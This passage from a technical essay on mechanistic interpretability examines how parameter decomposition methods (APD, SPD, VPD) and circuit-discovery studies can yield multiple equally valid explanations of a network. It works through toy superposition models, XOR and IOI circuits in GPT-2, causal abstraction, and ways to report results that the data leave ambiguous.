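where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays at full strength. If g is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1, and the network's output should stay the same regardless. The full loss is

squared error in the weights + β₁ × output error with random masks + β₂ × output error with one layer masked at a time + β₃ × Σ|g|ᵖ

The last term pushes the importance scores down, and the output errors stop them from falling too far.

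The random amounts matter because components can cancel each other out. If one component adds 2 to an output and another subtracts 2, a method that only removes them together could treat both as unnecessary, although removing either one alone changes the output. SPD also tests partial and separate removals, so it has to count both as important.

VPD makes this test harder by searching for the values of r that do the most damage, which random sampling rarely finds. It also puts whatever the subcomponents leave out of W into a remainder, always treats that remainder as unimportant, and penalises its size.

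VPD's other new loss discourages subcomponents that combine two unrelated functions. If s is a subcomponent's total importance over a batch of text, the penalty is s log₂(1 + s). One subcomponent with s = 100 has a penalty of 666, while two with s = 50 each have a combined penalty of 567, so the loss favors splitting the larger one. The ordinary importance penalty would be the same in both cases.

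### Five features in two dimensions

All three methods build on a test that APD and SPD both used, the toy model of superposition that stores five features as a pentagon. Its formula is

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where x lists the strengths of the five features. W has two rows and five columns, and column w_c is the direction of feature c in the plane.

Braun and colleagues proposed that this model has five mechanisms, one for each column of W. The mechanism for feature c is the rank-one matrix w_c e_cᵀ, which reads input coordinate c and writes along w_c. If only feature 3 is active, the other columns multiply zeros, so we can remove any combination of them without changing the hidden vector. The model then applies Wᵀ to read the features back out. Removing the same columns of W at this step changes the values for inactive features, but the bias and the ReLU turn these into roughly zero anyway.

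W has rank two, so matrix factorisations such as the singular value decomposition return at most two parts. Five parts are better by SPD's criteria because an input needs fewer of them on average. In the SPD experiments, each feature was active 5% of the time, so an input needs an average of 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 column matrices. With two parts, both are typically necessary whenever any feature is active, which happens on 23% of inputs, so an input needs an average of 0.45 parts. Splitting a column further would not help, since both pieces would be necessary whenever its feature was active.

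APD found the five directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but its columns were about 11% too short. It was brittle in two dimensions and needed a special adjustment to work. SPD used only five of its 20 available subcomponents, with a cosine similarity of 1.000 and lengths within 1% of the true ones.

Rotating the plane doesn't make this answer ambiguous. The write directions rotate with the network, and the read directions belong to the input, where each feature has its own coordinate. Parameter decomposition also avoids the ambiguity that the pentagon causes for SAEs, because it uses the inputs as well as the points in the plane. This partly depends on the toy model's simple inputs, however. In the middle of a language model, the vector that enters a matrix is already a mixture, with no labelled coordinate for each feature.

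### Adding an identity matrix

In a second version of the model, Bushnaq and colleagues inserted a 2-by-2 identity matrix, I, between the two steps:

output = ReLU(WᵀIWx + b)

The identity I leaves every vector unchanged. It was included to test whether SPD would keep splitting a linear map into finer pieces, as activation-based methods can. I has rank two, so it needs at least two rank-one subcomponents. With the five for W, the predicted total was seven, which is what SPD found. APD failed to find the right mechanisms in this model.

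The number of subcomponents is determined, but their directions are not. For any two perpendicular unit vectors,

I = u₁u₁ᵀ + u₂u₂ᵀ

Splitting I along the coordinate axes gives [1, 0; 0, 0] and [0, 0; 0, 1]. The 53-degree rotation from the French-and-formal example gives [0.36, 0.48; 0.48, 0.64] and [0.64, −0.48; −0.48, 0.36], which also add up to I. The directions don't have to be perpendicular, since [1, −1; 0, 0] + [0, 1; 0, 1] is also I. Any two read directions work if they aren't parallel, and they determine the write directions.

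Every such pair reconstructs the weights exactly. If both subcomponents are important whenever a feature is active, every pair also has the same importance penalty. By the symmetry principle, the individual subcomponents are then arbitrary, and only their sum is meaningful. It is natural to group them because they are important on the same inputs, and the group always sums to I. Bushnaq and colleagues grouped subcomponents by eye, because the right groups were obvious in their toy models.

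The figures for this model show two sizeable subcomponents that add up to the identity. The text doesn't discuss their directions, and the accuracy scores cover only W, where there is a right answer to compare with.

Bushnaq and colleagues came closer to this point when discussing a different toy model, which has 100 inputs and 50 neurons. SPD split the neurons' output matrix into 50 subcomponents, which they wrote "need not align with any particular basis". They considered this harmless because the 50 act together as one large component. In their plot, each subcomponent looks important for many inputs, but this doesn't show that the directions are arbitrary. Each neuron in the model serves several inputs, so a subcomponent that read a single neuron might look much the same.

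APD had divided the same output matrix into about 100 parts, roughly one for each input. Bushnaq and colleagues now think this was a mistake caused by a poor choice of k. The two methods have nearly the same stated aims, but they decomposed the matrix very differently because they selected the necessary parts in different ways.

### Would minimality choose the directions?

The importance penalty might still be lower for some ways of splitting the identity than for others. The following calculation, which is not from the SPD paper, assumes a perfect pentagon and perfect importance scores.

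A subcomponent contributes nothing when the incoming vector is perpendicular to its read direction. We can therefore choose one read direction perpendicular to feature 1 and the other perpendicular to feature 2. If these features lie at 0 and 72 degrees, the identity splits into

[0, 0.32; 0, 1] + [1, −0.32; 0, 0]

When only feature 1 is active, the hidden vector is a multiple of (1, 0). The first matrix maps this vector to zero, so SPD can drop that matrix. When only feature 2 is active, SPD can drop the second matrix. Almost every other input with an active feature needs both matrices.

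Any given feature is the only active one on 0.05 × 0.95⁴, or about 4.1%, of inputs. An ordinary pair of subcomponents averages 0.45 important members per input, while this special pair averages 0.37, or 18% fewer. SPD could detect the difference because its predictor for each subcomponent receives only the dot product of the input with that subcomponent's read direction, which is exactly zero when the subcomponent is unnecessary.

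No pair can do better, because a read direction in the plane can't be perpendicular to two of the pentagon's features. Minimality could reduce the continuous ambiguity to ten discrete choices, one for each way to choose two of the five features. It can't reduce it to a single choice, because rotating the pentagon by 72 degrees moves every pair of features to a different pair without changing the loss, so at least five choices must tie.

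The winning pair would also be easy to misread. The first matrix passes on feature 2 by itself but not feature 1, so someone who tested only those two features would call it the "feature 2" part. But features 3, 4 and 5 also depend on it.

Bushnaq and colleagues expected almost all the subcomponents of I to be important on every input. Both an ordinary pair and a special one roughly fit this expectation, so we can't tell from their reported result which kind SPD found. We could find out by measuring the read directions over many training runs. The directions should point anywhere if the choice is arbitrary, and at right angles to the features if minimality affects it. With the paper's settings, the special pairs lower the loss by only about 0.0002, so training could easily fail to find them.

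The paper's larger model has 40 features in ten dimensions, with a ten-dimensional identity matrix in the middle. Each of the ten subcomponents has a read direction that can be perpendicular to nine features at once, and there are more than 273 million ways to choose nine features out of 40. Even if the options are discrete, two training runs would be very unlikely to agree without some further preference among them.

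### Why the identity can't have one part per feature

Five features pass through the identity matrix, so we might expect five parts, as in W. A simpler case shows why this fails. Take the matrix 5I = [5, 0; 0, 5] and three features, 120 degrees apart:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

The matrix multiplies each feature by 5, so the obvious part for feature c is 5v_cv_cᵀ. But these three parts add up to 7.5I instead of 5I, because v₁v₁ᵀ + v₂v₂ᵀ + v₃v₃ᵀ = 1.5I. Lowering each part's weight from 5 to 10/3 corrects the sum, but then each part alone multiplies its feature by only 10/3.

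| | Weight 5 | Weight 10/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the three parts | 7.5I | 5I |
| Output for v₁ using part 1 alone | (5, 0) | (3.33, 0) |
| Output for v₁ using all three parts | (7.5, 0) | (5, 0) |

With the lower weight, parts 2 and 3 supply the missing third of the output for feature 1, so they can't be removed. Removing just one also makes the output point in the wrong direction.

No other choice of parts will work. A part that responded only to feature 1 would have to send v₂ and v₃ to zero. They span the plane, so it would send everything else to zero too, including v₁. W avoids this problem because its five input features are on separate coordinates, and a matrix can respond to one coordinate while ignoring the rest.

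5I should be treated as a single component. Its rank-one pieces are only a way of writing it down, like the pieces of the identity in SPD's model. A transcoder, which imitates a layer using a large dictionary of features, can still give each of the three features its own part, because its extra nonlinearities switch the other parts off. It could do the same for 300 features. But no change to the four numbers in 5I corresponds to removing one of those parts, so the parts don't describe how the original matrix works.

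### Are a network's weights a sum of mechanisms?

The example reveals an assumption of parameter decomposition that researchers call weight linearity. It holds that a network's weights are a sum of vectors, each of which is enough to run its own mechanism. A weaker assumption is that for any group of mechanisms, *some* setting of the weights runs that group and nothing else. Weight linearity also requires that these settings differ only by adding or subtracting fixed vectors.

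The pentagon model satisfies the assumption, but it is an easy case because each weight belongs to exactly one feature. The same is true of any network in which each neuron has only one function. It is harder to tell whether the assumption holds when several mechanisms share neurons.

A good reason to doubt this is that a neuron's response to one input depends on its other inputs. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(a − b), with a = 1 and b = 0.6. Its output is 0.4, but without the weight on b it would be 1. If b is nearly always present, it sets the threshold for the neuron's other inputs. A decomposition can handle this by counting the weight on b as important on nearly every input to the network, but if most weights had such effects, few parts could ever be removed.

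Theorists have designed networks that run many circuits on shared neurons and whose weights do add up in the required way, but nobody has yet shown that a trained network works like this. The model with 100 inputs and 50 neurons once looked like an example, but it probably isn't one.

Even the designed networks don't satisfy the strictest version of the assumption, because inactive circuits add a little noise. Suppose 100 inactive circuits each add or subtract 0.01 at random. Together they usually change the output by about 0.1, but an adversary who removed only the negative contributions could change it by about 0.5. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore don't require VPD to withstand every possible combination of removals, and they admit they have no fully satisfactory rule for how much resistance to demand. What counts as an unnecessary part therefore depends partly on how hard someone has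 searched for a combination of removals that does damage.

### VPD on a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed 24 weight matrices but not the token embeddings. The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents, with an average of 205 per token.

The subcomponents add up to the original weights very closely. With all of them switched on, the model's loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. With only the important ones switched on, the loss was 2.94, a level the original model reached after about 12% of its training.

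Removing the unimportant components in any combination worked less well. A search for a damaging combination made the model's predictions diverge from the original's by 0.83 after 20 steps and by 40 after 320 steps, on a scale where setting every weight matrix to zero gives about 67. The method therefore meets its third requirement only when the search is fairly weak.

The choice of search can make a large difference. For the prompt "The princess lost", the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. One search kept six subcomponents, which raise this to 0.895 when the rest are removed. But if an adversary can partly restore them, the probability falls below 0.0005. A second search, which took such an adversary into account, kept 150 subcomponents, and the adversary could then lower the probability only to 0.443.

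VPD also finds subcomponents in attention layers, which have no neurons. The second attention layer uses 15 query, 48 key, 226 value and 97 output subcomponents, most of them spread over several heads. One key subcomponent responds to the word "it", and another to newlines and the ends of texts. To study how query and key subcomponents interact, Bushnaq and colleagues multiply them, with the rotary encoding in between. This product doesn't depend on the arbitrary basis inside a head.

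The number of subcomponents VPD uses seems to be stable. By a stricter count, it used between about 6,500 and 7,000 in each of four runs whose capacity ranged from half to four times that of the main run, whereas transcoders used nearly all the features they had. The 5I example explains the difference. If VPD split a two-dimensional mechanism into many specialised pieces, the masks would often switch on several at once, and the output would be too large and point in the wrong direction.

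Different runs can return the same number of parts without returning the same parts, as the identity model showed. Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD from five random seeds and, for each part in one run, found the most similar part in another. The table gives the average cosine similarity of these best matches. The last column compares untrained sets of subcomponents.

| | After training | Before training |
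|---|---|---|
| Write directions | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Read directions | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Whole subcomponents | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Groups of subcomponents | 0.32 | |
| Transcoders with a loss on the model's output, like VPD's | 0.44 | |
| Transcoders with their usual loss | 0.81 | |

The figure for whole subcomponents overstates the disagreement, because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the similarity of their write directions multiplied by that of their read directions. If both are 0.5, the matrices' similarity is only 0.25. Still, the agreement is far from complete, and transcoders trained with their usual loss do much better.

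The low agreement also weakens one of the paper's arguments that VPD doesn't split features. Bushnaq and colleagues report that only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest run had more than one close match in the largest, compared with 57% for transcoders of two sizes. But if most subcomponents have no close match at all, few can have two, so the stable count is better evidence.

Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much disagreement between runs matters. They suggest that a network may have a space of equally good decompositions, each faithful to how it works, and they value that faithfulness more than consistency. The identity matrix is a small example of a network with such a space. But each decomposition would list its own parts, and the other decompositions would not support a claim about any part on that list.

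### Does clustering remove the ambiguity?

VPD has an explicit procedure for grouping subcomponents, which SPD lacked. It starts with each one in its own group and repeatedly merges pairs, with some randomness, to reduce the cost

sum over groups of s × (log₂k + α × rank)

Here s is how often the group is important, k is the number of groups, and the rank is the number of subcomponents in the group. A group counts as important if any member is. The first term measures how long a description must be to name the groups an input needs, and the second measures how many subcomponents those groups contain. α sets the balance between the two terms.

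The result depends on α even in the toy model. Applying this cost to the seven subcomponents of the identity model, with features active 5% of the time, gives these groups:

| α | Ordinary pair for the identity | Special pair for the identity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identity whole, but features also start to merge | Identity whole, but features also start to merge |
| 3 | Identity whole, five features separate | Identity whole, five features separate |
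| 10 | Identity whole, five features separate | Identity split in two, five features separate |

The special pair is one of the ten that would reduce importance if merged. Its members are not always important together, so clustering keeps them separate when α is large. For α between about 1.4 and 6.3, clustering removes the ambiguity by returning the expected answer whichever pair training found, because the pair has the same sum in every case.

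We don't know the correct grouping for the language model, so we can't check α against it. Suppose two subcomponents are important equally often, and each is important on half of the other's inputs. With 10,000 groups, the rule merges them if α is below 6.6 and keeps them apart if it is above. Bushnaq and colleagues say they did not tune α carefully, partly because most subcomponents were easy to interpret without grouping. Their rule compares importance only at the same token position, so it can fail to group a query and a key that work together from different positions.

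Other clustering rules can give completely different groups. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner tested ten rules on the same 20 SPD and VPD decompositions of toy networks and scored the resulting groups against the known ones. A perfect match scores 1, and a random grouping scores about 0.

| Rule for grouping subcomponents | Score |
|---|---|
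| Important together, using the full importance scores | 0.99 |
| Important together, counting scores above 0.1 | 0.98 |
| Important together, counting scores above 0.01 | 0.76 |
| Similar by K-FAC, a gradient-based measure | 0.25 |
| Similar effects on the output, by the Fisher measure | −0.01 |

Mayner had expected the Fisher measure to do best. The three best rules use the same idea, but lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.01, VPD's default, spoiled many of the groups. All the rules also received the correct number of groups, which nobody would know for a language model.

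In another test, with 27 artificial decompositions, the Fisher measure scored 0.36 and the rules based on joint importance scored about zero. Mayner warns against drawing strong conclusions from this result, because the importance scores in this test carried no useful information. The result does show that grouping parts by when they are important works only if the importance scores are good.

Joint importance also did best on the 67-million-parameter model. For the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", the groups it selected restored 99.9% of the lost preference for "her", while the groups from two gradient-based rules restored almost none. This supports using joint importance to find groups that preserve behaviour, but the test is somewhat biased towards it because VPD's importance scores are trained to preserve the model's output, and the test measures how well that output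 is preserved.

If most of the disagreement between VPD runs came from arbitrary directions inside well-defined groups, clustering should remove most of it. In the identity model, two randomly oriented perpendicular pairs would have an average best match of 0.82, and grouping each pair would raise this to 1. In the language model, grouping raised the match only from 0.28 to 0.32. Either the runs found different mechanisms, or the clustering failed to put the right subcomponents together. We can't tell which until someone tunes the clustering and repeats the comparison. Until then, VPD's results depend partly on the choice of α and threshold.

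## Can causal experiments decide between competing explanations?

Two runs of VPD can return different sets of parts that each reproduce the network's output. A natural way to choose between them is to change something inside the network and see which explanation predicts the result. Researchers do this by deleting parts of a network or replacing their activations with values from another input.

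Causal experiments rule out many bad explanations, but they can't decide between explanations that predict the same result for every experiment. Explanations that differ only by a symmetry always make the same predictions. Suppose one researcher describes the hidden layer of the French-and-formal network along its original axes, and another uses axes turned by 53 degrees. Both can predict the effect of removing any direction, because each can translate the other's directions into their own coordinates. They can learn from experiments what every direction does, but not which pair of directions to count as the layer's parts.

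Better experiments can reduce ambiguities that have other causes, such as a test that is too easy or a network that computes the same answer in two ways.

### Checking every explanation of a small network

The XOR network that Méloux and colleagues searched exhaustively has 18 connections, so there are 262,144 ways to keep some and delete the rest. With four neurons in each hidden layer instead of three, there would be about 268 million.

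They tested two common strategies. In "where-then-what", a researcher first finds a circuit and then works out what its neurons compute. In "what-then-where", the researcher starts with a candidate algorithm and uses interventions to look for where the network holds the algorithm's intermediate results.

Neither strategy gave a unique circuit, interpretation or algorithm for XOR, and the number of valid explanations rose steeply with network size.

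It's easy to see how one circuit can have two interpretations. Suppose neuron p computes "x₁ or x₂", neuron q computes "x₁ and x₂", and a third neuron combines them:

| Inputs | p | q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 1 | ? |

No input produces the last row, because q can't be true when p is false. The third neuron could therefore be computing either "p and not q" or "exactly one of p and q". We can find out which by forcing p to 0 and q to 1. The output will be 0 if the neuron computes ReLU(p − q), which is the first reading, and 1 if it computes |p − q|, which is the second. The network never enters this state on its own, so someone who cares only about its normal behaviour may not mind which reading is correct.

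A researcher could also decide that a *low* value of p means "true", which changes p's label from "or" to "neither". No experiment can refute this choice, because it only renames the values.

A series of posts on a similar XOR network tried to break such ties. In *How Far Can Observation Take Us?*, several circuits matched the full network on all four inputs, and testing them on noisy or unusually large inputs did not clearly favour one. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* then swapped activations between runs to test whether each circuit could restore the behaviour and whether disrupting it destroyed the behaviour. Several circuits scored perfectly on both tests. Applying both tests to the rest of the network left a single set of neurons with the best score, but several ways of connecting those neurons still tied.

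*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a 2026 workshop study, examined when such ties arise in small networks trained on Boolean tasks. Wider hidden layers produced significantly more equivalent circuits, while training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly associated with uniqueness. Simpler tasks led to networks with one causal pathway but increasingly redundant circuits. Counting the circuits that pass a test may therefore be a poor way to estimate the number of mechanisms.

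### Fitting an algorithm to a network

The theory behind "what-then-where" is causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing the algorithm's variables has the same effect on the answer as making the corresponding changes inside the network.

Suppose a network is given two pairs of symbols and must output true if both pairs match or neither does, and false otherwise. One candidate algorithm first computes whether the left pair matches and stores the result in a variable v. To test it, we run the network on AABB, where both pairs match, and on ACDD, where only the right pair does. We then copy the part of the hidden vector that supposedly holds v from the second run into the first. In the algorithm, changing v to "no match" switches the answer for AABB from true to false. If the network's answer switches too, the algorithm passes this test. Its score is the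 share of such swaps for which its answer matches the network's.

The part that holds v doesn't have to be a group of neurons. Distributed alignment search learns an orthogonal matrix, assigns some of the rotated coordinates to v, and adjusts the matrix until the swaps have the right effects. If P is the projection onto the chosen subspace, a swap produces

new vector = h_base + P(h_source − h_base)

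Rotating the axes inside the subspace doesn't change the projection P, so the search can identify a subspace but not axes within it. Rotating the whole residual stream doesn't change the best possible score either, because the learned matrix can compensate for the rotation. But stretching an attention head's value space can change the angles between directions, so the best score there could depend on an arbitrary choice of basis.

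In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) let the alignment map be any reversible function instead of a rotation. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm for a task then counts as an abstraction of any network that solves it. The two main assumptions are that different inputs always give different hidden vectors, and that for each possible output, every layer has some hidden vector that produces it.

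In rough outline, the proof uses the fact that the hidden vector identifies the input, so a complicated enough map can look up the input and write the algorithm's variables into the new coordinates. After a swap, those coordinates may not correspond to any real input. In that case, the map can translate them back into whichever hidden vector produces the answer the algorithm requires. The map therefore performs most of the computation, and the network supplies little more than a distinct code for each input.

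In the experiments, the flexible maps also succeeded on networks that couldn't do the task, a result that goes beyond the theorem. In one task, indirect object identification (IOI), the model is given text such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm uses the order of the names to choose one.

| Alignment map | Where it assumes a variable is stored | Result |
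|---|---|---|
| None | In its own neurons | Generally the lowest scores |
| Rotation | In its own linear subspace | Scores fell in the last layer of the symbol-matching network; on IOI they followed the model's skill during training |
| Flexible nonlinear map | Anywhere, in any reversible code | High scores in every layer for two of three algorithms; 100% on IOI in untrained language models |

A test is informative only if a wrong explanation can fail it, and restricting the maps to rotations makes failure possible again. The restriction also lets researchers ask in which layer a variable is easiest to find. But it assumes that networks store variables in linear subspaces, and Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify preferring it. Even the rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task themselves. Nor does a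 restriction guarantee a unique answer, since Méloux and colleagues' rival algorithms both passed without an elaborate map.

It also helped to test the maps on sentences with names that were absent from the training data, where the flexible map scored poorly. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists for the inputs in question, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on new inputs.

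### Circuits with almost no edges in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for rival circuits in GPT-2. Their circuits consist of edges, each carrying the whole output vector of one attention head or MLP layer to another. Rotating the residual stream therefore doesn't change which edges belong to a circuit, so the choice of axes can't explain why two circuits differ.

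Researchers found one circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) and then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. Each circuit had to work with all edges outside it set to zero.

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy on its own | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of GPT-2 without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The circuits share only 96 edges, or 4.1% of all edges that appear in either one. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. Eight other tasks gave similar results, with overlaps between 5% and 11%. Chen and colleagues conclude that a single task can have several distinct mechanisms, all of them active when the model runs normally.

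The last row of the table shows that GPT-2 without circuit A still contains 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 edges, so it is hard to argue that the two "distinct" circuits are nearly the same.

If B were a separate mechanism, it should mostly survive the removal of A. Either the 96 shared edges are crucial, or the thousands of other edges interfere with what remains of B.

Repeating the search suggests that the edges shared by different circuits are important. Across 20 circuits found with the penalty, 11 of 7,382 edges appeared in every one. Twenty random circuits of the same size would almost certainly share none, although Chen and colleagues stress how small the fraction is. The 11 edges scored over 90% on their own.

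Together, just three of the edges scored 86.7%. They form a path from the input words through the first MLP layer to one attention head, and then to the output. Removing any one of the three from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31%. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three from the search, it found no good circuit for the whole task, although it found good ones for each of the two name orders separately.

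The three-edge circuit may also be solving an easier problem than researchers intended. It supplies the head's values but not its queries or keys, so the head can only average over the text rather than attend to particular words. An average is enough here because the wrong name appears twice and the right name once. Earlier research on GPT-2 found that this head lowers the scores of words already in the text, which would penalise the repeated name more. If so, the circuit favours the right name because it appears less often, and it should fail on prompts that mention both names equally often.

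A stricter criterion does make circuits more alike. Chen and colleagues also used a method called Edge Pruning with two goals. When circuits only had to get the IOI answer right, the least similar pair overlapped by 6%. When they had to match GPT-2's probabilities for every possible next word, the minimum overlap was 34%. On a task about code documentation, it rose from 11% to 34%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the stricter goal retains edges unrelated to the task. That may be true, but fewer circuits can meet the stricter goal, which also makes those that do more alike.

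Their theoretical argument relies on the same margin for error. Many edges each contribute a little to the output, so different sets of edges can add up to nearly the same output. If the right answer is comfortably ahead, these small differences don't change which answer wins.

### One mechanism or several?

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* draws nearly the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. Its main task is copying. The input contains a random sequence of words and later repeats the beginning of that sequence, and the model has to supply the next word. Separate searches with rare and common words produced 75 circuits from five Pythia models.

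In the largest model, circuits from different frequency bands shared 37% of their edges on average. Circuits from repeated searches in the same band shared only 39%, so the low overlap between bands is little evidence for separate mechanisms. When the paper added the edges found in only one band to those found in every band, performance on the other bands improved 81% to 97% as much as performance on that band. Internal activations were also interchangeable between bands.

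These tests could have missed a real difference, so the paper tried them on small transformers trained to copy from the prompt when given one cue and use a memorised answer when given another. The tests detected the difference. But they can't detect specialisation in individual features or token positions, because the circuits treat each attention head or MLP layer as a unit and combine all positions.

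Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a mechanism. Chen and colleagues infer distinct mechanisms mainly from low overlap, whereas *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examines whether the circuits do different things. The second approach is better because a model can send the same information along many edges. The evidence for one mechanism is good for copying. IOI is less settled because Chen and colleagues deliberately reduced the overlap between their circuits, and the copying study did not. Exchanging activations between circuits A and B would be a useful next test.

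Sometimes a task involves several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) groups examples by which parts of the model matter for them and finds a circuit for each group. In Llama 3.1 8B, some of these circuits worked only on their own variant of a task. Others transferred in only one direction. For example, a circuit for problems with three operands also worked on problems with two, but the two-operand circuit failed on three. Pooling all the examples can hide such differences. Finding several circuits in this way doesn't make the explanation ambiguous, because each mechanism handles different inputs.

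Rival explanations can also turn out to describe the same solution. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* argues that this is true for modular addition. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes testing whether two models share an interpretation without first writing the interpretation down.

### Which ambiguities can experiments remove?

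Redundancy is a common reason why circuits differ. Suppose a model has two routes to an answer and either is enough. The search method ACDC checks edges one at a time and deletes those whose removal barely changes the output. It can delete whichever route it checks first, and the other then looks essential. Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which ACDC checked the heads within each layer, an order that has no meaning in a transformer. The circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges appeared in every run.

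Removing the routes separately and together would show that either one is enough, and this fuller description doesn't depend on the order of removal. VPD's search for damaging combinations of removals is a test of this kind.

| Cause of the ambiguity | Example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Axes inside a swapped subspace | No experiment on the same network |
| Redundancy | Two routes, either of which is enough | Removing parts separately and together |
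| An easy test | Counting names instead of identifying their roles | New inputs, or matching the full output |
| An overly flexible map | An algorithm that fits an untrained model | A simpler map, or unseen names |

Even in stronger tests, researchers have to decide what replaces a deleted activation, and different choices can favour different circuits. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* found that published circuits for IOI and code documentation did much worse under a more precise test, and argues that the "correct" circuit is undefined until someone specifies the test. Researchers also commonly take the shortcut of keeping every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the chosen edges. Measured effects also vary from input to input, so *Mechanistic Interpretability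 as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats them as statistical estimates.

### When several explanations are good enough

Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could either tighten their criteria or, pragmatically, accept any explanation that lets them predict or control the model. Engineers can use either set of axes in the French-and-formal network, because both give the right prediction for every experiment. Someone who wants to *understand* the network may still be dissatisfied, because neither set of axes is the one it "really" uses.

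The pragmatic view works less well for explanations that agree only on the tests run so far. The two readings of the XOR circuit make the same predictions until someone forces p to 0 and q to 1, so they are not equally good for an engineer who plans to edit those neurons.

Controlling a behaviour can also require knowing more than one valid circuit. The three-edge circuit reproduces most of GPT-2's behaviour on IOI sentences on its own. But if a developer deleted one of its edges to stop GPT-2 from completing these sentences, the full model would still choose the right name at least 99.8% of the time.

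## How should a method report what it cannot determine?

A report of the three-edge circuit in GPT-2 should mention that other circuits also work. Economists, climate scientists and statisticians often publish results that their data only partly determine, and interpretability researchers can adopt their practices. They can limit a report to what all the valid answers share, pick one answer by a stated rule, describe the whole set of valid answers, or measure how much a method's answer changes from run to run.

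### Reporting only what the answers share

For this kind of report, we list the symmetries of the part of the network we are studying and publish only quantities that all of them leave unchanged. For an attention head without rotary encoding, we would publish the product W_QᵀW_K and its singular values instead of W_Q and W_K. For a circular feature, we would publish the plane instead of a pair of axes. We can write a plane down as its projection matrix,

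P = u₁u₁ᵀ + u₂u₂ᵀ

which is the same for every pair of perpendicular unit vectors u₁ and u₂ in the plane.

Averaging an arbitrary answer over all the equivalent choices can make it invariant. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (2023) proves this for symmetries that act on a network's inputs. The idea also works for changes of basis if we average a quantity that doesn't cancel out. For example, averaging uuᵀ over all unit vectors u in a plane gives P/2, where P is the orthogonal projection onto the plane, so the result identifies the plane. Averaging u itself gives zero for every plane.

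Invariants, however, are hard to interpret. In a model with a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, W_QᵀW_K has about 17 million entries, and a researcher still has to work out from them what the head attends to.

The report also depends on a correct list of symmetries. If we forget that a head's value space can be stretched, we might report the angles between value vectors, which are arbitrary. If we list a symmetry that the network doesn't have, we discard real differences. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) compared image classifiers trained from different seeds using two similarity scores. One score was unchanged by any rotation, and the other only by the reordering and positive rescaling that ReLU neurons allow. In an early layer, the average similarity was 0.77 by the first score and 0.62 by the second. Treating that layer as free to rotate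 would have hidden part of the difference between the networks.

### Choosing one answer by a stated rule

A canonical form is easier to read. Factor analysts often use a rule called Varimax, which picks the rotation that maximizes the variance of the squared loadings within each factor, summed over the factors. For the pupils' marks, Varimax picks the verbal and mathematical factors, which score 0.137 on this measure, over the factors for general ability and a leaning towards maths, which score 0.058.

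Varimax doesn't fix the order of the factors or their signs. *Efficiently resolving rotational ambiguity in Bayesian matrix sampling with matching* (2021) fixes both by matching each solution's columns to those of a reference matrix, and its method can handle hundreds of factors. A similar rule for the geometry of a network's hidden layer is to choose the weights with the smallest sum of squares.

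Such rules take little effort to apply, and two researchers who follow the same one can compare their results. But readers may forget the rule and mistake the answer for a discovery about the network.

A convention can also damage structure that a model was designed to have. *Generalized infinite factorization models* (2021) warns that aligning solutions after fitting destroys the sparsity built into the model's loadings, so it instead reports the single sampled solution with the highest probability.

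In *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, Srinivas argues that it is risky to rely on structure that training happened to leave behind, and that developers should instead constrain models during training so that their internals are less arbitrary. Which constraints would work is still an open question.

### Describing every answer that fits

Economists have a well-developed version of the third approach. They use vector autoregressions to predict several economic series from their recent past, and they attribute the prediction errors to separate shocks, such as a change in the supply of oil. The data determine these shocks only up to a rotation. As *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) explains, economic theory can narrow the choice, for example by requiring that a shock raise a certain price. The rotations that remain make up the "identified set".

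Economists can find the range of effects that the set allows by drawing many random rotations, discarding those that break the restrictions, and recording the smallest and largest effects among the rest. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) uses this approach for the oil market, where the data and restrictions determine the effects of supply shocks within a fairly narrow range.

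We can do the same for the French-and-formal network. If we allow only rotations, hidden unit 1 computes pa + qb, where

(p/2)² + q² = 1

The original network has p = 2 and q = 0, and the one rotated by 53 degrees has p = 1.2 and q = 0.8. If we had a reason to require both weights to be nonnegative, we could report that p lies between 0 and 2 and q between 0 and 1.

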